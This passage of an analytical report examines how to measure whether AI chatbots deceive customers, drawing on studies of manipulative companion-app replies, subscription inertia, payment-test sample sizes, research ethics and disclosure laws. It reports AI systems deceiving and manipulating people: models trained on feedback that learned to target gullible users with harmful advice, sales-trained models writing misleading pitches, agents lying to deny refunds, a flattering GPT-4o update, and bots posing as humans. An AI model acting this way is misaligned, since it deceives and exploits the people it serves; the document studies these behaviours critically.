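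In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app that ended with one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table puts the two experiments side by side:

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or polite | 15.9 | 0.23 | 45.6 |
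| "I want to say one more thing" | 97.8 | 3.60 | 43.0 (not significant) |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63.3 | 1.59 | 73.8 |
| Demands an answer | 55.1 | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43.1 | 0.98 | 47.9 (not significant) |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 41.7 | 0.93 | 70.0 |

All five replies kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The hint of something left to say had by far the largest effect, and it did not detectably raise people's intention to drop the app, although readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that tracked only time spent and cancellations would see only benefits from it. Readers of the needy and forceful replies, however, said they would be much more likely to drop the app.

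Longer chats didn't mean people were enjoying themselves more. De Freitas and colleagues tested the hint again with a nationally representative sample and found that the hint made people more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy the conversation more. They also read 250 chats from the first experiment in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, so some of what counted as engagement was people repeating their goodbyes.

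These experiments measured minutes of use and stated intentions, not how many months people stayed subscribed. The people who rated their intention to leave had only read about the app, and someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year might react quite differently.

Also, not all of the replies are deceptive. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, so nobody was deceived about that. The hint misleads only if the chatbot has nothing particular to say, and "I need you" misleads only people who take it literally. The results are evidence that a chatbot can hold people's attention by pressuring them. Pressure is therefore another possible explanation for high retention, besides a good product or a false belief.

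### Subscribers who forgot

People also keep paying because they do nothing to cancel. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied ten subscription services using records from a large payment card network. Their method relied on banks replacing customers' cards, for instance expired ones. A customer whose card is replaced usually has to give the service the new details to keep the subscription, whereas in other months it renews unless he cancels.

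Cancellations rose to about four times their usual level in the months when customers' cards changed, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer ‘Inertia’ Boosts Subscription Firms’ Revenues by 200%*. Many of those who left had apparently been paying for something they no longer wanted, since the services had not changed and the bank's timing was unrelated to whether a customer still liked the product.

Einav and colleagues estimated that obstacles to cancelling roughly double, on average, the revenue a seller gets from the same initial subscribers. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

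Not everyone who left at that point had forgotten the subscription. Strulov-Shlain points out in *Discussion* that people may fail to act either because they aren't paying attention or because acting takes effort, and renewing may take effort too. A customer who quite liked the service may not have bothered to find his new card. The jump in cancellations may therefore overstate how many subscriptions were unwanted.

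If many customers of a dating site or companion app keep paying through inattention, a large part of its retention may have nothing to do with what its chatbot said. Retention in the months when customers' payment cards change would be a better measure, because the people who stay have actively chosen to. But a man who still believes that a bot is a woman would renew then too, so the figures would still include customers who stay because they were deceived.

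### What happens when the truth comes out

A jump in cancellations just after customers learn the truth is better evidence of deception than complaints or retention alone. It includes people who would never have complained, and its timing makes other explanations less likely. Rao and Wang's study found a similar effect for ordinary goods sold with misleading health claims, whose sales fell after the FTC's orders and the news about them.

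Ashley Madison's revenue is poor evidence of how customers respond to deceptive chatbots. Morris reports that in July 2016 the company said its revenue for the year was running about 25% below the year before. By then, reporters had exposed the site's bots, but hackers had also published customers' names, which would have driven people away from even an honest site for affairs. The annual figure doesn't show how much of the drop was due to each.

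A better example is Operation Level Up, which the FBI began in 2024 to identify victims of cryptocurrency investment scams and notify them without waiting for them to complain. The FBI estimates that the operation has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million. According to *The Scale of Elder Fraud in 2025*, from the consumer website Retirement Scam Guide, the operation had notified 8,103 victims, 77% of whom hadn't known they were being scammed.

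If that figure is right, more than 6,000 people were being scammed and had no reason to complain, ask for a refund or stop paying. Before the FBI contacted them, they would have looked like loyal investors. The savings suggest that many would have sent more money without the warning, although the total is an estimate of payments that never happened. The 77% also applies only to the victims the FBI found. These scams weren't necessarily carried out by AI, so the operation shows how the method works but doesn't measure how well AI deceives people.

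A company could apply the same method to a chatbot by emailing subscribers that they have been writing to a bot. But any email about a subscription also reminds people that they are paying for it, and the subscription research suggests that this alone can lead some to cancel. A random group should therefore get only a reminder of the price. Suppose that 2% of subscribers cancel in a normal month, 8% after the price reminder and 14% after the email about the bot. The news about the bot then accounts for only 6 of the 12 extra percentage points.

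Some people will ignore both emails and stay subscribed without deciding anything. To count them properly, the company would have to ask both groups to confirm that they want to continue, and end the subscriptions of those who don't reply.

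## How many people a payment test needs, and what distorts it

A company needs about 420 subscribers in each group to tell a 14% cancellation rate from an 8% one, as in the example of the two emails. Most payment tests need far more people, because purchases are rarer than these cancellations and the differences between groups are smaller.

The number depends on the size of the difference and on how much people vary:

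people per group = 7.84 × (variance in one group + variance in the other) ÷ difference²

Variance is the square of the standard deviation. For a yes-or-no outcome such as a purchase, it equals r × (1 − r), where r is the share of people who buy. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when the two groups don't really differ. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a true difference of the chosen size.

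The formula gives these results for one test with judges and two with payments. The judges' verdicts are compared with a fixed 50%, so that row uses one variance instead of two. The last row sets average spending to 1.

| What the test has to tell apart | Calculation | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| A 60% rate of "human" verdicts from 50% | 7.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1² | 196 verdicts |
| A 0.6% purchase rate from 0.5% | 7.84 × (0.00596 + 0.00498) ÷ 0.001² | about 86,000 per group |
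| A 5% change in average spending, when the standard deviation is ten times the mean | 7.84 × (10² + 10²) ÷ 0.05² | about 627,000 per group |

A test that compares two machines, instead of comparing one machine with a fixed value, would need 384 verdicts on each, which is still very few.

The purchase test, which looks for a rise from 0.5% to 0.6%, needs far more people than a test for a rise from 50% to 60%, although both are increases of a fifth. In two groups of 86,000, only about 430 and 516 people would buy anything, and the rest add very little information. Chen and colleagues had 59,316 conversations from five months of records at the matchmaking service, where about 0.5% of conversations led to payment. At that rate, it would take more than 14 months to collect the 172,000 conversations needed for both groups.

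Spending is even harder to measure, because people differ both in whether they buy and in how much they pay. If one customer in 100 spends $100 and the other 99 spend nothing, the standard deviation is about ten times the mean.

Doubling the difference between groups cuts the number of people needed to about a quarter. If telling customers they were talking to a bot cut the purchase rate from 0.5% to 0.1%, roughly the same proportional fall as in *Machines vs. Humans*, about 2,900 people per group would be enough. A test with a few thousand customers can therefore detect the effect of a false belief that drives most of a company's sales, but not one that raises sales by a fifth.

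### How noisy sales are in practice

Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 experiments in which large US retailers and financial firms showed online adverts to some people and not to others. The firms spent $2.8 million on the adverts and shared individual customers' purchase records. In the median campaign, the standard deviation of sales was 9.83 times the mean.

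A typical retail advertising campaign cost 14 cents per person. Customers spent an average of $7, with a standard deviation of $75, and the campaign had to raise that average by 35 cents to earn a 25% return. Lewis and Rao calculated that an experiment with 2 million people would usually detect that increase, but one with 200,000 would miss it 74% of the time.

Only 3 of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a campaign that earned a 50% return from one that broke even. In nine of them, a campaign that broke even would most likely have shown no detectable effect on sales. The published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), reported that the median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a campaign with an estimated return of 20% could plausibly have lost 30%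 or made 70%.

The financial firms had the most trouble measuring returns, because people either opened an account and became valuable customers or brought in nothing. The median experiment on new accounts would have had to be 1,241 times larger to tell a 10% return from zero, compared with 61 times for the retailers. Subscriptions and dating memberships are similar in that people either join or don't.

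Payment tests of deception may still work despite these figures. Most people barely look at an advert in the margin of a web page, whereas a false belief about who is writing to them may influence them much more. Lewis and Rao also wanted to know whether the adverts were worth their cost, which takes more precision than detecting any effect at all. They warn that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. But a researcher who expects a deceptive bot to change sales by only a few percent would still need a very large sample.

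### Distortions that random assignment removes

A large sample doesn't fix the comparison if the groups also differ in some other way. Suppose a dating site sends most of its bot messages in the week before Valentine's Day and sales go up that week. Many of the new members would have joined anyway. Similarly, according to *Case Studies in Advertising*, firms schedule campaigns for their best markets and peak seasons, so a chart of sales before and after a campaign tends to overstate its effect. Random assignment removes this distortion because both groups are measured over the same period.

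The distortion can be much larger than the effect itself. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advert costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, so the advert pays for itself if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If the firm shows it to people who were already ten percentage points more likely to buy, that difference is 600 times the advert's effect. Ten points is a big gap for most products, but even with a purchase rate of 0.5%, viewers only a tenth more likely to buy would produce a gap three times the advert's effect. Lewis and Rao quote a 2008 article in which the president of comScore, a data company, called measuring an advert's effect "straightforward" and recommended comparing people who had seen the advert with people who hadn't.

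Companies also often credit a sale to the last message the buyer received, which has much the same flaw as Match's 24-hour count. If a man buys a membership to keep writing to a real woman, but the last message he received was from a bot, the bot gets the credit. Random assignment avoids this because nobody has to decide which message caused which purchase.

Researchers also have to decide how long to count payments. If the bot's message makes a man buy on Friday instead of the following Monday, a test that ends on Sunday will show an extra sale, but a month-long test will not.

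### Distortions that remain

Random assignment makes the difference between two averages trustworthy, but the averages don't show how many people account for it, as with bots A and B. This matters if the deceiver targets particular people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, violence or theft. Even when only 2% of the users were gullible enough to reward bad advice, the model learned to identify them from clues in their background and encourage them to give in, while giving the others sensible advice.

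If a sales bot took an extra $50 from each of 2% of users and nothing extra from anyone else, average spending would rise by only $1. Detecting a $1 difference instead of a $50 one requires about 2,500 times as many people in each group, if spending varies equally in both cases. A spot check could miss the victims altogether, since a random sample of 100 users has a 13% chance of including none of them. Complaints may not reveal them either if the bot tends to target people who are unlikely to complain.

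Researchers can partly solve this by recording signs of vulnerability before they assign people to groups and reporting results for vulnerable people separately. But they have to guess which signs matter, and the bot may have learned different ones.

A few very large losses can also distort the result. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people spend $1 each on average. If one man in the group with the undisclosed bot sends it $20,000, his group's average triples. Random assignment would balance out such spending over many tests, but the result of this one depends mostly on which group he was assigned to. Researchers could count payers instead of dollars, or cap each person's spending at, say, $500. Either would make the result steadier but discard most of the worst loss in the test. It would be better to report the number of payers, the capped average and the full total side by side.

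Finally, a finding about one product may not hold for another, as the loan and shampoo results suggest. Price could matter, since someone who would readily give a bot $5 for a phone app might insist on a phone call with a human before paying $1,000. Customers' trust could matter too. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested AI customer-service agents that had a business reason to deny customers something they were owed, such as a refund. Among the 11 models that lied often enough for a useful comparison, the share of conversations with a lie stayed near 38% however trusting the customer was, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones.

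The customers were simulations with a fixed rule for when to check a claim, so the percentages are weak evidence about real people. But they show how the same agents could look three times as deceptive to someone who judged them by results, even though they lied equally often. Random assignment within one company's customers can't correct for this. The only remedy is to repeat the test with other customers, products and prices.

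### When the measure becomes the goal

All these distortions can occur without any change to the bot. A different problem arises when a company uses the payments to change it. According to Goodhart's law, which Chen and colleagues cite in their study of sales scores, a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

A regulator can use payments to detect deception by comparing disclosed and undisclosed versions of a finished bot. But if a developer trains the bot to bring in more money, the training rewards whatever raises payments, which may include deception. Choosing between finished versions by their sales has a similar but slower effect, because the developer may end up keeping the version that misled customers most profitably.

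Companies already train models on what people do. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to write adverts using records of how often people had clicked on earlier ones. Advertisers with access to the model got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than advertisers with a version that only imitated good examples. Jiang and colleagues would have preferred to use purchases, but found them too rare and noisy, so noise affects training as well as testing.

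*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested in a simulation whether this kind of training makes models more deceptive. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote pairs of sales pitches for electronic goods listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between the pitches, and the researchers trained the models on the winning pitches. In a second version of the training, the models also learned to predict the customers' reasons.

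The full results show that the 6.3% increase in sales and the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, which the study's summary links, come from different versions of the training. The second column shows how often customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. Another AI model, GPT-4o, judged which pitches misrepresented the product.

| Model and training | Contests won | Misleading pitches, before and after | Relative rise |
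|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28%, 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, winning pitches and reasons | 55.9% | 2.28%, 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91%, 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, winning pitches and reasons | 50.5% | 0.91%, 1.27% | 39.6% |

The 14.0% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products, but by the formula above, detecting a difference that small reliably would take roughly 36,000 pitches from each version. The better evidence is that the rate rose in all four rows, and again in all four when they repeated the experiment with a different kind of simulated customer. The models had also been told to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

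Qwen's results count against using sales to measure deception, because its misleading pitches increased the most in relative terms while its sales barely improved.

The main caveat is that the buyers were simulated. El and Zou did show real people pairs of descriptions from the Llama model, and these people preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But they only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and spent nothing. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might punish a model for making things up. Real customers can also return a "silicone" case that turns out to be hard plastic, which the simulated customers couldn't do.

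### The flattering version of GPT-4o

A similar problem arose in a real product in April 2025, although the measure was users' approval rather than payments. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

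OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, it tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings and usage looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead because users seemed to like the update. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reports that this version had done best in tests because people came back to it more often, and that the team responsible for the model's tone had warned against releasing it.

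It isn't clear that this was deception, since OpenAI says it didn't intend the behaviour and plenty of users can recognise flattery. But someone who quit a job because ChatGPT had praised a bad business plan would have acted on a false belief, and might well have given the praise a thumbs-up. The test couldn't separate users who got good help from users who enjoyed being told they were right. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, we also can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

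### Newer results on training for profit

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, rewarded a model with money more directly. They had copies of Qwen3-8B bargain with each other over cheap goods such as rice and soap, and trained one side to maximise its own profit. The trained sellers got higher prices, and in one version the average price was more than the item was worth to the buyer. An AI judge's rating of the sellers' honesty fell by up to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 4. In repeat tests with more expensive goods, prices again moved in the trained side's favour and honesty again fell.

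Only part of the extra profit came from misleading messages. When the researchers let the two sides exchange only offers, the trained sellers still got higher prices, but in one condition the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. The sellers' tough offers raised the price, and the conversation helped close the sale. Profits alone would not show how much of that conversation was dishonest.

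The refund study, *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, first checked that each model knew what the customer was owed, to tell lies from mistakes. By contrast, training small models with rewards that favoured the company produced no statistically significant increase in how often they lied. Training them on grades for deception made their lies more successful in ordinary conversations, where they had no business reason to lie, but didn't make them lie more often when they had such a reason.

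The experiments used only a few small models, so they could have missed a modest increase in deception. The tasks also differed. A seller who hides the lowest price he would accept nearly always gains from it, whereas an agent that denies a refund may be caught if the customer looks up the policy. Together, the studies suggest that rewarding a model for sales can make it less honest, depending on the task.

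Adding a deception check to training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Williams and colleagues used AI judges to remove problematic conversations from their training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. A disclosure test could fail in the same way if a company trained its bot to make the disclosure effect as small as possible. The bot might become so useful that customers didn't mind talking to a bot, or it might learn to chat so convincingly that they forgot the notice. To keep the test useful, the company would have to leave the test results out of training.

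### Who already has enough customers

Large companies could fairly reply that they routinely run tests of this size. One retailer in Lewis and Rao's study assigned more than 3 million people to each group. Jiang and colleagues ran a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers and about 640,000 versions of adverts. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week when OpenAI withdrew the flattering update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The 172,000 people needed for the purchase test in the table would be about one in 2,900 of those users.

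For companies like these, the reply is right. The numbers look impossible mainly to outside researchers, who can pay 200 people to judge a chatbot but have no access to millions of customers or their payment records. Good payment tests are therefore scarce more because these researchers lack the data than because such tests can't work.

The reply doesn't help a company with 5,000 customers, unless it can pool its results with those of similar companies. It also doesn't make every effect measurable. Lewis and Rao found that to detect the smallest differences they considered, such as a 5% return versus none, most of the advertisers would have needed a larger budget than they had or more people than live in the United States.

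Access to existing records wouldn't be enough either if a company had only ever compared greetings that didn't say its chatbot was software.

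## What ethics and law allow in such tests

A company could fill that gap by having a bot sell to real customers and tell only some of them that it is a bot. The result would be informative because customers would be spending their own money without knowing they were being studied. But if the disguise affects what people buy, some of them will pay for something they would have refused had they known. The company could protect them by warning them first, but then it could no longer make the comparison.

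### Consent, risk and debriefing

US researchers who study people work under three principles from the Belmont Report of 1979. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2017) applies them to bots that pose as ordinary users. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires that a study's benefits outweigh its risks, and justice requires a fair distribution of both. The Common Rule, the federal policy that puts these principles into practice, lets an ethics committee waive consent if the risk is minimal and getting consent would be impracticable.

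Minimal risk means roughly the risk people face in daily life. Losing $30 to a fake dating profile may be an everyday risk, but in a payment test the researcher would create that risk.

Psychologists may deceive participants if the benefits justify it, but must eventually debrief them by telling them what was false. Economists generally forbid deception, mainly to protect later experiments, since people who have been tricked once may expect it again. A payment test could cause the same problem. A customer who learns that last month's agent, "Anna", was software may treat next month's human agent as a bot, making the company's later comparisons less reliable.

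According to Krafft and colleagues, surveys show that economists and participants object more to outright lies than to omissions. A sales bot that never mentions that it is a bot deceives by omission at most, but it lies if it answers, "No, I'm a real person." A researcher could therefore reduce the ethical problem by having the bot answer honestly when asked, although the test would then reveal less about companies whose bots lie. This wouldn't help much on a dating site. Krafft and colleagues would count a bot's declaration of love as a lie because the bot feels nothing, and a bot that showed no interest in anyone would not behave much like Ashley Madison's bots.

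### Companies testing their own customers

The Common Rule covers research that US federal agencies conduct or fund, so a company that experiments on its own customers with its own money mostly falls outside it. In 2014, Facebook published an experiment in which it had changed how much emotional content appeared in about 689,000 people's news feeds. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* reports that Facebook defended the experiment by citing its data policy. Cornell University, where one of the authors worked, decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

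Companies have to obey consumer and privacy law, but nobody has to approve their experiments beforehand. This exemption helps explain why the clearest result on undisclosed sales bots comes from a financial company's calls to its own customers.

There is a reasonable argument for giving a company some freedom to run such tests if it already uses an undisclosed bot with every customer. If it adds a notice for a random half of them, it deceives fewer people than before and learns what effect the notice has. Stopping the experiment would leave everyone uninformed. The argument doesn't work for a company that introduces a disguised bot in order to study it. It also weakens as results come in, because a company that knows the disguise is costing customers money has no research reason to keep using it.

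### Secret bots on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments there without telling anyone.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes how language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, another model picked a winner, and the software posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, and some came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. Others were tailored to the reader's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from that person's earlier posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*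 found that the instructions for this guessing stated that the users had given informed consent, although they had not.

The researchers asked a university ethics committee to review the project in April 2024. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and made nonbinding recommendations that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its moderators later said they would have refused permission, so the researchers couldn't have both followed the advice and run the same study.

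According to the moderators' announcement, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), the review committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers also later switched to personalised ones without consulting it. It is unclear who was responsible. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment afterwards.

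In April 2025, the moderators told the forum's members that AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, said he felt violated by the experiment, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the findings would be disproportionate.

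The researchers at first defended the experiment as important enough to justify breaking the rules. They later apologised. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they promised not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data.

### What the secrecy bought

The researchers defended the secrecy to the forum by arguing that experiments with consent can't show how people behave when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them, as they wouldn't with a real propagandist. The same limit applies to experiments on how customers respond to sales bots. In Ho's report, the Oxford bioethicist Angeliki Kerasidou accepts that research with high social value can sometimes justify deception, though she regards informed consent as a cornerstone of ethical research.

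But the experiment wasn't a good test of deception. All the groups that Jaidka and Ahmed describe received undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers had no comparison group of users who knew they were reading AI. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* gives figures of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta for every 13 comments. A user might have awarded a delta because of a good argument, a false life story or both. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 42.9% of the 1,532 comments in the public archive claimed some identity or personal experience for the author, but the archive doesn't show which comments belonged to which group, so nobody can now use it to compare the groups.

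Running the test on Reddit also caused problems. According to the researchers, Reddit hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts within the first two weeks. Pursuit also criticises the lack of controls for other bots, trolls and deleted posts. Dominique Sprumont, who heads a Swiss cantonal ethics commission, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". That seems right here, since the case for skipping consent depended on what the researchers could learn by doing so.

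Including openly labelled AI comments would have made the experiment more informative and deceived fewer people. Such comments can still be worth testing, since Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that a bot could broaden the range of arguments even when participants knew it was AI.

The experiment may also have made the forum less useful for later research. Sara Gilbert of Cornell asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). If they don't, a second experiment there would test warier people.

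### An approved week of deception

The romance-scam experiment involved a longer and more personal deception, but its volunteers had agreed to be in a study. Gressel and colleagues told them the study was about how people form relationships online and that they would text with two partners for a week. The volunteers also agreed that the researchers couldn't explain everything in advance. One of the partners was a language model with instructions to deny being one if asked.

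An ethics board approved this on four grounds:

- The risks were no greater than those of ordinary online messaging, where people are often unsure who is writing.
- Telling volunteers about the model would have made the results useless.
- No version without deception was feasible.
- Volunteers would hear the truth as soon as the week ended, and could have their data deleted.

The researchers screened out people in severe distress. They banned romantic talk, links, pictures and calls, set up automatic alerts for signs of distress, and had someone read the chats twice a day. They could stop a conversation and refer the volunteer to counselling. They recorded no cases of distress, but the debriefing was still hard on one volunteer, who said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

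For ethical reasons, the partners asked volunteers to install a harmless app instead of sending money. Gressel and colleagues warn that their figures don't predict how many people would have sent money. Installing an app takes a minute or two, and someone who does it to please a new friend may well refuse to send that friend $5,000.

The other safeguards also changed the test. Volunteers had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the researchers couldn't see how many would have ignored the first message, as most targets of a real scam presumably do. A week was too short to show what happens after months of contact. And people in a university study have good reason to think nobody will be allowed to rob them, which probably makes them more trusting than they would be of a stranger's text message.

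Neither team measured the effect of a false belief about the machine's identity. The Zurich researchers had real users who didn't know about the experiment, but they couldn't ask those users what they believed without revealing it. Gressel and colleagues could ask their volunteers, but they had no comparison group that knew about the machine. Such a group would have been easy to add because the volunteers had already agreed not to be told everything, but splitting a sample of only 22 would have left very few people to compare.

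### Where the law requires disclosure

An ethics committee can waive consent, but it can't waive a law that requires a bot to identify itself.

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers since 2 August 2026 to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious from the context. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, but not the duty to disclose chatbots. The amendment also gave providers of existing generative systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-made text, pictures and sound in machine-readable form.

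The Act requires that people be told they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction. This rules out a test in which the bot reveals itself only at the end of the conversation, after the sale, or never. The Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, so a university that built its own bot might have a defence. A company testing its sales bot probably wouldn't, because the exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

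A separate part of the Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026). This ban covers a technique only if it seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover.

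The middle condition depends on the same comparison that a disclosure experiment makes, so a company that ran one could produce evidence against itself. The harm condition probably excludes a $20 subscription that someone regrets. It could well cover a bot that persuades a man to hand over his savings, but no serious ethics committee would approve a test of that.

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, applies to someone who uses a bot online and intends to mislead a person in California about its artificial identity. The user must also aim to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. A bot that hides what it is but describes the product accurately may therefore be legal under this statute. A user who discloses the bot is not liable under it. The definition of "online" covers public-facing websites and apps,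 which seems to exclude ordinary phone calls.

Other states have since passed laws that don't all depend on intent:

| Law | When it took effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | 2024, amended 2025 | Businesses must say that a customer is dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks |
| Maine | 2025 | Businesses must give a clear notice if a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human |
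| New York, companion chatbots | November 2025 | Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start and during long conversations |
| California, companion chatbots | January 2026 | Operators must give a clear notice if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human |

Maine's law is the most direct obstacle to an undisclosed sales bot, since a company can break it without meaning to deceive anyone. Utah's law would allow a bot to wait until a customer asks before disclosing that it is a bot.

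Where the law requires a notice, researchers could still show some customers the least prominent version it accepts and others a much more prominent one, as Zomato did when it compared its usual advertising label with a bright highlight. Asking some customers in each group what they believe would show how far the stronger notice had corrected false beliefs. The test would not count people whom the weaker notice had already informed, but every customer would get at least the information the law requires.

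### Substitutes for the forbidden test

Here is what remains of the ideal test if researchers replace some part of it:

| Substitute | People risk their own money | People don't know about the test | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money from the researcher | No | No | Yes |
| Automatic refund | Briefly | Yes | Yes |
| Advance consent to deception | Up to an agreed limit | Partly | Yes |
| Old company records | Yes | Yes | Only if the company made one |
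| Fraudsters as targets | No, mostly time | Yes | Possible |

Giving people money to spend is the easiest to defend, since nobody can end up poorer than they began. But people tend to take more risks with money they have just been given. Researchers can reduce this problem by having participants earn the money first, perhaps through an hour of dull work, though the amounts are usually still small.

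An automatic refund gives customers their money back after debriefing unless they confirm that they still want the product. This protects people who would never claim a refund themselves. It also reverses the usual bias, because some satisfied customers won't bother to confirm and will look as though they bought the product only because they were deceived. Customers have still been deceived without their consent, and a refund doesn't make the late notice legal in the EU.

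Consent in advance is more promising. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments in which people agreed to text conversations without being told whether their partner would be a human or an AI. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), participants also consented first, and the researchers told them at the end who or what had been trying to persuade them. These were short online studies, so participants presumably stayed alert throughout.

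A longer version could get closer to ordinary life. People might agree to let a seller mislead them at some point in the next six months, without being told how, on the understanding that the researchers will repay any loss. By the fourth month, many would have stopped looking out for it. However, those who sign up would probably be less bothered by deception than most people, and it isn't clear that a general warning at the start would count as telling someone three months later that he is talking to a machine.

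Old company records involve no new deception, and regulators can demand them. However, the company may never have disclosed its bot to anyone, which would leave no comparison group. The new laws could help, because a company that hid its bot from all its customers until August 2026 then had to add a notice in the EU but not necessarily elsewhere. Comparing the change in its European sales with the change in a country that has no such rule would give a rough estimate of the effect of disclosure. The comparison should also allow for the usual August dip in sales at many European businesses.

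### Wasting fraudsters' time

Fraudsters have less claim to honest treatment, which makes them tempting test subjects. "Lenny" is a set of recordings of a rambling old man that people play to unwanted callers. The software plays the next clip when the caller stops talking, without interpreting what the caller said. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon analysed 200 recorded calls in 2017 and found that the average call lasted just over ten minutes.

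The time callers spent talking to Lenny, a recording, is better evidence of deception than most of the payment figures, even without a comparison group who were told what Lenny was. Nobody has much reason to spend ten minutes trying to sell something to a recording, so most callers would presumably hang up at once if they knew. Still, a caller who is paid by the hour may not mind, and the calls came from public recordings, which may favour long and funny ones. Some callers were also ordinary telemarketers, who hadn't necessarily defrauded anyone.

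We wouldn't learn much about customers from the results. Callers hoping for a sale want to believe that a confused old man is real, and Lenny doesn't ask them for money. Persuading scammers to pay would be closer to a payment test, but it would be fraud.

Tests on scammers also raise a moral problem, because the people they harm may not all be criminals who chose the work. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 115 low-level scammers, most of whom were trafficking survivors. Workers in the compounds they studied faced threats of violence for missing quotas, so a bot that wastes a syndicate's time could lead to a beating for the person at the keyboard.

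### Using stolen data

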